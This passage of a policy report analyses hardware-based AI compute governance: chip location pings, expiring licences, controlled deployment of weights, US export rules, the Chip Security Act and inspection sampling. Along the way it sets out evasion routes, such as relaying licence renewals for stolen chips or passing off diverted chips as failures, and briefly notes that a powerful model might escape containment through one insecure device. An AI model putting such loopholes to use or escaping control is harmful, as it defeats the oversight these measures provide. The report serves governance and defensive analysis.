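A developer could also move only part of the work to unregistered chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training networks are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could perform 8 × 10²⁴ on registered chips and another 4 × 10²⁴ on older, unregistered ones. The full run would exceed the limit, but the receipts would show only the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP performed on registered chips.

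Enforcement is more useful to developers who want to reassure each other. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which a company locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and can't undo the lock early. If the company routinely renews each commitment well before it expires, a failure to renew gives its rivals early warning that it may stop following the rule.

Controlling high-risk facilities also works well for protecting model weights, because the developer, like the regulator, usually wants them kept secure. Under controlled deployment, an employee who copies the encrypted files cannot use them. Devices could also log every transfer, so the developer could prove that the weights had gone only to approved chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a logical wall around a set of trusted devices.

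Containing a model depends on the least secure device. An attacker has to defeat thousands of chips to get round a limit on training, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a powerful model might escape through just one.

### Sensitive sites

A biological laboratory could use the same kind of accounting to show that it isn't training a dangerous model on its data. The guarantee processors read the laboratory's work on site and send out only a conclusion, such as "these chips ran no AI training this month". They can also confirm that a chip was idle.

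An outsider who worries about fine-tuning would need almost perfect accounts. Suppose the laboratory has 200 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. They can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, so they could train a model like Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, in under a year. If the receipts account for 95% of the chips' capacity, training such a model on the remaining 5% would take about 17 years. But fine-tuning Evo 2 on one ten-thousandth as much data as it was trained on would take roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the unaccounted 5% could perform in less than a day.

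The proof also covers only the laboratory's own chips, so the laboratory still needs guards, searches and isolated networks to stop anyone from taking the data elsewhere.

Enforcement could prevent more if it also covered other equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest building guarantee processors into DNA synthesis machines, which could then block sequences found in extremely dangerous pathogens. This would work whether a person or a model placed the order.

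Military sites could use similar proofs. Aarne and Petrie imagine an isolated data centre that releases only short statements that it has followed the rules. Drones are harder to check, because a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. A state might also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one once a war began.

### A data centre loses 2,000 chips

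The owner of a data centre abroad with 100,000 Nvidia H200s could secretly sell 2,000 of them. H200s are about as fast as H100s but have more memory. The buyer could use the 2,000 chips to run 83 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, or to perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days, a little over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

**Location checks alone.** The missing chips stop responding to pings, but so do chips that are broken or switched off. If 1% of the centre's chips are normally unresponsive, the removal raises that number from about 1,000 to 3,000, which would be obvious if it happened in one day. If the owner removes 40 chips a week for a year, the weekly change may look like ordinary variation, although a regulator who keeps a record for each chip will notice that some never respond again.

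The regulator then sends an inspector. Without the pings, the inspector would have to choose chips at random from the whole centre, where 98% are still present. The chance of finding at least one missing chip among *n* would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so the inspector would have to ask to see about 150 to reach 95%. With the pings, the inspector can choose from the 3,000 silent chips, of which two-thirds are missing, and asking to see three gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The owner will probably face a penalty, but the buyer can keep the 2,000 chips offline and run them for as long as they last.

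**Expiring licences.** If each licence lasts 30 days and the authority refuses to renew it, the stolen chips will run for at most another month. That is enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

A dishonest owner could prevent this by continuing to apply for licences for the stolen chips. The buyer sends the owner a random number from each stolen chip, the owner submits it with those from the remaining chips, and the buyer receives the new licences by email or on a memory stick. The licensing authority sees 100,000 valid requests from a customer in good standing. Licences therefore need to be combined with location checks or inspections. If the authority renews a licence only when the chip's response to a recent ping shows that it is in the right place, a missing chip will stop working even if nobody has noticed the theft.

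**Controlled deployment.** Suppose the centre also runs a closed frontier model under controlled deployment. Unplugging the chips erases the decrypted weights from their memory, and any copies on stolen disks are encrypted. To run the model again, the buyer needs a new decryption key from the developer. The developer will refuse if it has removed the missing chips from its approved list. Until it learns of the theft, though, the chips may still look legitimate, so checking their location too would be safer. Without a key, the buyer can't run the protected model but can still use the chips to run Kimi K3 or anything else.

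Together, the three controls would deal with the theft fairly well. The regulator would probably find out, the chips would stop working within a month, and the buyer could not get the closed model without breaking into a chip.

Now suppose another group has bought 64 H200s elsewhere with none of these mechanisms, so the chips work without server pings, a licence or a developer's approval. At the price used earlier, they would cost a little over $1 million. They fill eight servers, enough to run two copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests. In 90 days the chips could perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training, so the group could fine-tune models easily but would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

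The controls at the large data centre affect this group in only two ways. They keep the closed model there out of its reach, and they reduce the supply of smuggled chips, which may raise the price of uncontrolled ones. If the price doubled, 64 chips would cost a little over $2 million, which would stop some groups but not a wealthy one.

A single diverted rack could supply that many chips, since a standard GB300 rack holds 72. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that Bloomberg had traced one GB300 rack at the site to the server maker Gigabyte Technology.

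### Choosing the facilities

Governments could choose high-risk facilities by owner, country, size or the models they hold. Each method misses different sites.

Choosing facilities by owner works for companies that already have a bad record, but smugglers can use someone else's name. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that executives of the Southeast Asian buyer helped prepare false documents that showed it as the final user. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the purported buyers of servers bound for China.

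A list of countries is harder to evade with a shell company, but it burdens every honest business in those countries. It also has to include every place where chips might go missing. The Supermicro servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia, and only then to China. Smugglers can switch routes when a country is added to the list.

Size is easier to observe, because large sites need so much power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that US companies notify the government of their large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs. Auditors of the largest centres could later receive detailed but anonymised reports of how customers use them. It is hard to decide where to set the size limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000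 H100-equivalents and concludes that nobody can yet say which is right. With a limit of 10,000, a site with 9,000 would not be covered, though it could perform nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A lower limit would cover many more ordinary businesses.

Choosing sites by the models they hold makes most sense for preventing theft. But weights are files, so a data centre with no frontier model could receive one within hours. Controlled deployment would largely solve this problem for the models it covers, because they could run only at sites the developer had already approved. A regulator would still have to find out which sites held all the other frontier models.

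Any list will also miss unknown sites, and Epoch AI's survey located only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips spread among many small owners will be much harder to control later. It recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies.

That would make the chips easier to find but remote use more important. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks can't detect remote use. Avellar separates checks on where chips are from checks on who uses them and what for. Because BIS has few staff, the guide would leave much of this work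 to exporters, cloud companies and accredited auditors.

Smuggling continues alongside remote use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same hearing, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Moving to an unlisted site is harder for large users than for small ones. A state that wants 100,000 chips in one place has to obtain the hardware and a great deal of electricity, and it may well attract attention. Someone who needs 64 chips can put them in a small office building or rent them from a little-known company. Targeted controls therefore tend to miss small users and have a better chance of catching large ones.

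### Guarding the few sites with frontier weights

If frontier weights exist at only a few sites, protecting those sites might give most of the benefit of controlling every chip, at far lower cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a regulator has to monitor every copy of a model to restrict how people use it, which becomes impossible once copies have spread. Regulators may therefore be able to restrict use only while the weights are kept in a few places.

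For the strongest protection, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to resist an operation by 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Computers that handle model weights would sit in an isolated "weight enclave" inside a single building, run only approved software, and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

The speed limit is useful because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost 11 months to send out a model with 2.8 trillion one-byte weights. The same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a few hundred people or AI agents to use the model at once but far too little for a service with millions of customers. The draft also keeps the whole network off the internet, so it suits a model a company uses for its own research. A model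 the company sells to the public would have to run somewhere else, probably at many sites and with weaker protection.

Developers can't build all of this yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protecting data in memory depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several permitted operations, which current chips can't prevent. The group behind the standard hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

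Security specialists consider the work important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, so the group probably doesn't expect hardware alone to keep states out.

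It is hard to say how much theft these controls would prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a theft by a state might never become public. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Even perfect security would only delay the spread of a model's capabilities, by about seven months in the case of Mythos Preview. The delay could be longer for capabilities that are harder to reproduce. Guarding the best unreleased models will matter more if they move further ahead of the published ones.

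A government can guard only sites whose owners want to keep their weights secret or must obey its rules. Moonshot deliberately published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so better security at American data centres would not have kept them from anyone.

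## What do export rules cover today?

US export rules apply to nearly every powerful data-centre AI chip, but their requirements depend on where the chip is going and who will own it. Sending an H100 to a Chinese company requires a licence that officials may refuse, while sending one to a British company normally requires no licence, and sales inside the United States are unrestricted. The rules therefore fall between targeted controls and comprehensive coverage. The first of them date from 2022, so there is some evidence of how buyers respond.

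### Performance thresholds

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The performance score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

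Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the connection. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections but the same speed at AI arithmetic.

In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, so every chip that scored 4,800 or more came under control. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Chips that scored at least 2,400 came under control if their density was at least 1.6, as did chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both rules because it scored 2,368, just under 2,400, and had a density of about 2.9, below 3.2.

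| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule for China | 2023 rule for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to more than 40 further countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where officials worried that chips would be passed on. And it covered companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they wanted to install the chips. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still rent chips there.

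### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States came closest to comprehensive coverage in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. The licence would have been only a legal permission, with no mechanism inside the chip.

The framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips more or less freely. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, could expect refusal. For each of the roughly 120 countries in between, the framework capped ordinary imports through 2027 at a combined performance score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s by that measure.

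Companies could avoid the national caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting conditions on their data centres, including the security standards the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. An American cloud company with this status also had to keep at least half of its AI computing capacity in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies. The framework would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights.

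The framework did not cover small orders. A buyer in one of the middle countries could import chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million a year without an ordinary licence and without counting towards the national cap. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough to run around 40 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 or to perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days. The exemption made sense for a policy meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, but the framework would hardly have hindered a criminal group that needed a few servers.

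On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group.

Some conditions on facilities and uses remain. According to Avellar, operators in an older programme for validated data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year to BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls. Americans who help train a model may also need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under an arms embargo.

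### Gulf data centres and sales to China

The administration turned to agreements with individual countries. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, enough for several million AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100s. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not list. Avellar notes that G42 is developing a framework to show outsiders how customers use its chips.

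These controls are targeted because they attach conditions to particular owners and sites. Such an agreement can impose stricter conditions on a data centre than a general rule could. But outsiders can't judge how well it guards against resale or remote misuse without knowing the conditions.

The policy on China has changed several times. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then began granting them that summer. In January 2026 it moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case decisions for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high. The rule also requires independent testing in the United States and caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

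The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals included chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government designates as Chinese military companies. The committee also said Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts.

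The approved chips may not all be delivered, and some may be weaker models. But if all 879,000 arrived and were H200s, they would add more computing capacity than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Location checks would also be of little use, because these chips would already be in China. A check could confirm that a chip was still in the right country but could hardly show whether Alibaba had passed it to an army laboratory in the same city.

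### The Chip Security Act

Existing export rules do not require chips to report their location, but the Chip Security Act would. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, as Transformer reports, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version.

Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that it should also prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, which would have made the chips themselves enforce the rules. The sponsors dropped this part, so the bill covers only verification.

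They also loosened the remaining requirement. The original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an addition to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It allows a year and accepts several kinds of evidence:

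- inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The second method would suit a company like Microsoft or Amazon, which could vouch for the chips in its own data centres abroad as long as it kept continuous control of them. The department could also vary the requirements by region and company, for example by accepting statements in Germany but requiring pings in Malaysia.

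The June text covers only chips and computers that already fall under the main export-control categories for AI hardware and that their makers design or market for data centres. It excludes central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The data-centre condition makes it narrower than the 2023 export rule, which controlled Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a score of about 5,300.

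The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. It would take effect when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed overseas would therefore seem not to be covered until someone re-exports or transfers it.

#### Limits on disabling chips

The bill does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a region lock, or any other feature that might reduce what a chip can do, or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require such features, without forbidding them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers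 unchanged.

The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, within two years of the law taking effect and annually for three years after that. It could then require suitable ones within a further two years. If the law took effect this month, basic location checks would begin around the end of 2027, and the first stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030.

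BIS could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This would be useful whether controls apply to high-risk data centres or to all AI compute. Companies might also have to tell BIS when a check fails, after a reasonable time for repairs.

In return for industry's compliance, the bill would require the department to consider relaxing export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. The department could also waive the requirements if foreign chips without the mechanisms were becoming a serious competitive problem, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

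### The defence bill of December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the text contains the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The House had not yet voted on the text when it came out, so none of the three is law. Negotiators may also have changed details of the June version.

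The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more of their sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It would not directly affect finished chips, but it matters for hardware controls because Huawei's chips would not carry an American mechanism. The more of these chips China can make, the less any rule on Nvidia's chips can achieve. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act provisions (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

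McGuire also says the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This requirement may matter more than the tracking provisions. According to Avellar, export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, although BIS could attach conditions on cloud use to a chip licence.

Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to one have a good chance of becoming law. They can still be removed before the bill passes. In 2025 a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got another export-control measure removed. This year lawmakers became more willing to act after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

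### Can companies comply?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had put nothing in writing but had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

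Foster is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his account would be weak evidence on its own. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia also plans to require some foreign customers to use its location software.

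Trade associations want someone to validate the technology on a global scale before the law requires it. The Action Fund objects that nobody can do this without first deploying it. The June text could avoid this problem by letting the department start in a few high-risk countries and expand if the checks worked. Firms could comply even if pings proved unreliable, because the text also accepts inspections and company statements, but it is much less certain that the checks would catch a skilled smuggler.

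Nvidia has publicly objected mainly on security grounds, saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a reasonable argument against a hidden way to control a chip, but it is weaker against an openly documented location check that cannot turn the chip off. The White House was more open to tracking. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, said in August 2025 that officials were discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves to improve tracking.

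China has objected to tracking and to the wider package. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing responded to the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill by denouncing American chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). If Chinese buyers come to see American chips as a security risk, they will have another reason to choose Huawei's, which American authorities cannot track.

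### Who would do the checking?

Under a tracking law, people would still have to investigate failed checks. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that this would fully make up for the bureau's lack of resources. The IAPS guide, first published in August 2026, describes ten checks, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting the private auditors who would carry out many of them.

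| Check | What it examines | Who would carry it out | Avellar's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing of export documents | Location | Auditors, exporters or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | BIS or auditors | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | BIS or auditors | Medium |
| Live video tour | Location | BIS or auditors | Medium |
| Random return of chips | Location | BIS or auditors choose the chips, and owners send them | High |
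| Pings | Location | Chipmakers build the system, and exporters or users run the checks | High |
| Stricter customer checks | User | Exporters or auditors | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Auditors, with review by BIS | Medium |
| Comparison of stated use with line of business | Use | Auditors | Low |
| Audits of rented compute | Use | Cloud companies, reporting to BIS or auditors | Medium |

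Avellar and a co-author based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. All three methods rated high check location. No method for checking who is using a chip, or what for, is rated above medium.

The most unusual idea is random returns, in which BIS would pick a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, three times the 150 or so that BIS would need to sample to detect a 2% loss. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips, so Avellar suggests starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

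Avellar estimates that pings would cost under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper figure is less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS.

Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. But they must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. Avellar would have exporters look up who really owns the customer before a sale, with automated searches of company records in high-risk cases, and would have auditors check that exporters carry out these searches. A new shell company with clean paperwork might still pass these checks.

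For cloud companies, the proposed audits would add up each customer's compute from usage logs and billing records. A customer could stay under a limit by renting from several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar would apply the audits only to customers above some threshold. The guide acknowledges that people working on weapons of mass destruction might not use enough compute to reach that threshold.

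### From legal workarounds to smuggling

When a rule closes one way of getting chips, some buyers move to another. The clearest example is the switch to the A800 and H800 after 2022, which was legal and left Chinese companies with little loss except somewhat slower connections between chips. The 2023 rule counted only arithmetic speed, so a redesigned chip had to give up much more performance to be legal. The H20 stayed legal only because Nvidia had given up most of the H100's arithmetic speed.

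Most of the documented smuggling dates from 2024 and 2025, after the 2023 rule closed the H800 loophole. This timing is consistent with buyers switching from legal workarounds to smuggling, but it doesn't prove they did, because demand for AI chips was growing everywhere during those years and investigators were also looking harder.

The export rules seem to have kept a lot of compute out of China despite smuggling. Companies applied for licences to sell China 3.4 million chips, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which suggests that smugglers met only part of the demand. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different periods and types of chip, and applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell. But companies would have had less reason to seek so many licences if smuggling had been an easy substitute for lawful purchases.

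The approvals for China may also test whether the controls were driving buyers to smugglers. If they were, smuggling of H200s should fall once Chinese companies can buy them lawfully. Smugglers would then have more reason to concentrate on Blackwell chips, which remain banned. The GB300 rack that Bloomberg traced to a Chinese data centre in November fits this pattern, but one rack is too little evidence to establish it.

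Renting has been the largest legal workaround since 2023, and it can overlap with smuggling. Megaspeed could buy Nvidia's chips for its own data centres and rent them out. A federal indictment alleges that it helped to divert technology to China, which the company denies, according to The Business Times. An official who saw only the company's orders might not have been able to tell renting from smuggling. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a November commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

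If Congress requires licences for remote access, Chinese developers will probably look for other ways to get compute again. Some may rent through shell companies, which cost less to set up than a smuggling operation and don't require moving hardware. This will be harder for large developers than for small ones, because a cloud company can hardly overlook a customer that uses 50,000 chips for three months. Others may buy smuggled chips or turn to Huawei.

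Small groups in countries without restrictions have not had to change their behaviour. A group in London that wants 64 H200s to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can buy them today without an American licence. The Chip Security Act might require the chips to report their location, but this would not stop the group, because the chips are allowed to be in London. The same group in Ohio would not face that requirement.

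## What would comprehensive coverage add, and what would it require?

Comprehensive coverage would put the same mechanism in every new data-centre chip, whether it was bound for Ohio, London or Shanghai. Thieves and smugglers could no longer find new chips without it, because chipmakers would have stopped producing them.

The benefit of comprehensive coverage depends on what the chips block. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, enough to perform four training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. If every chip had blocked unauthorised training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the block had withstood attack, the smuggled chips could not have performed even one. But such a block would hardly affect a small group that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on 64 H200s. Stopping that group would take a stricter rule, such as a licence that an authority can refuse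 to renew, or a list of approved models.

Under targeted controls, a developer can prove that no forbidden training run took place at its own site. Comprehensive coverage, with every data-centre AI chip reporting its use, would also let governments say that no such run took place anywhere, except perhaps on chips that did not report.

That exception matters even if it is small. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and 99% of them report, the other 500,000 could still perform three runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Ruling out even one would take about 99.7% coverage. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,200 H100s, so ruling that out would take more than 99.99%. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their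 share of the total. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, so they aim for very high coverage.

### Chips that "go missing"

If chips only report what they do, their owners can hide them and stop the reports. Aarne and Petrie warn that even a government that had signed an agreement might let some of its chips "go missing" and move them to a secret data centre. It could plausibly deny this, because some chips really do fail or disappear.

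Ordinary failures alone would provide a lot of cover for diverting chips. In the study mentioned earlier, a data centre replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, a country with a million H100s would replace 4,500 a year. If its government reported twice as many failures and kept the chips that still worked, within a year it would have enough of them to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

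One remedy is to check reported failures. Aarne and Petrie would have owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The devices could also log when they were on and off, so that inspectors could ask about any gaps. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction.

Enforcement deals with missing chips more directly and would, in principle, reduce governments' need to know who owns each one. But someone with a hidden chip can spend years trying to break its protection, so Aarne and Petrie would still inspect chips for tampering, which requires knowing where they are.

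### Which chips would count?

An agreement would have to define the chips it covers. Aarne and Petrie think the American export rule of October 2023 shows that a workable definition exists, since buyers would have had less reason to turn to smuggling if the rule had left out many useful chips.

However, the rule left out Nvidia's H20, so a definition that covers inference would have to consider memory as well as arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks use.

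Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registering chips fairly low. Registration costs little and would make it easier to add controls later if weaker chips turned out to be dangerous. Governments would also have to keep renegotiating the threshold above which chips must have a flexHEG. A flexHEG can reject a software update that the parties have not approved, but it cannot stop a country from making new chips without flexHEGs.

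### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because so few plants can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication to installation and halt production at any plant whose chips could not be tracked this way. They doubt that anyone could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, given how large and complex such plants are. Scher and colleagues would begin by monitoring the production of memory and processors, the packaging that joins them, and the later testing and assembly.

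Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had sabotaged the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the machines that make guarantee processors so that switching them to another design would require an international inspector's approval. The processors would then go to randomly chosen testing facilities that are independent of the manufacturer. Each major bloc could keep a representative at every plant.

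Inspectors would randomly pick perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices for much more thorough testing. They would try to break into each one to see whether it disabled itself, and compare detailed images of some chips with the approved design.

Let *p* be the fraction of devices tested and *n* the number that an attacker has compromised. Each compromised device has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of testing at least one is

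1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie call the formula the chance of sampling none, but it gives the chance of sampling at least one.) The calculation assumes that the test always recognises a compromised device. The last column below gives the results if it recognises only half of them.

| Compromised devices | Chance of detection with a perfect test | Chance if the test recognises half |
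|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

An attacker gains nothing by spreading the devices over several shipments, because the chance of detection depends on their total number. Sampling would therefore probably expose a plot to produce 5,000 of them. If each was as fast as an H100, that many devices could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

Testing one device in 1,000 would probably miss a plot involving 100 compromised devices, which could run four copies of Kimi K3 if they had as much memory as H200s. To have a 95% chance of catching a plot of that size, inspectors would have to test about 3% of all devices. If factories made 10 million devices a year, that would mean 300,000 thorough tests instead of 10,000. Someone who wants to steal a closed model might need only one compromised device, and testing one in 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance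 of catching it.

Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, which helps against these smaller plots. If 100 devices out of 10 million were compromised, a customer who bought 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of receiving any of the compromised ones. A state buying a million through many companies could still expect to receive ten of them.

### The registry and the chips already in use

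With a registry, inspectors would know where to look and whom to hold responsible if something was wrong. Aarne and Petrie want it to cover the chips, the buildings that hold them and the equipment that makes them.

| Registered item | What a random inspection would check |
|---|---|
| Chips with the device | The registered owner still has them and nobody has tampered with them |
| AI chips without the device | The owner still has them and has not put them in a powerful unregistered cluster |
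| Data centres | They contain no unregistered AI clusters |
| Chip plants | They are not making unregistered AI chips |
| Chipmaking machines | They are still on the registered production line |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, then require an updated list every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch.

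Chips already in use without the mechanism would be harder to register. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect it to cover most chips fairly easily, since a few multinational companies own them, but acknowledge that a government could make companies falsify their records. *The Closing Window* adds that smuggled chips may have no records, and that governments expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand.

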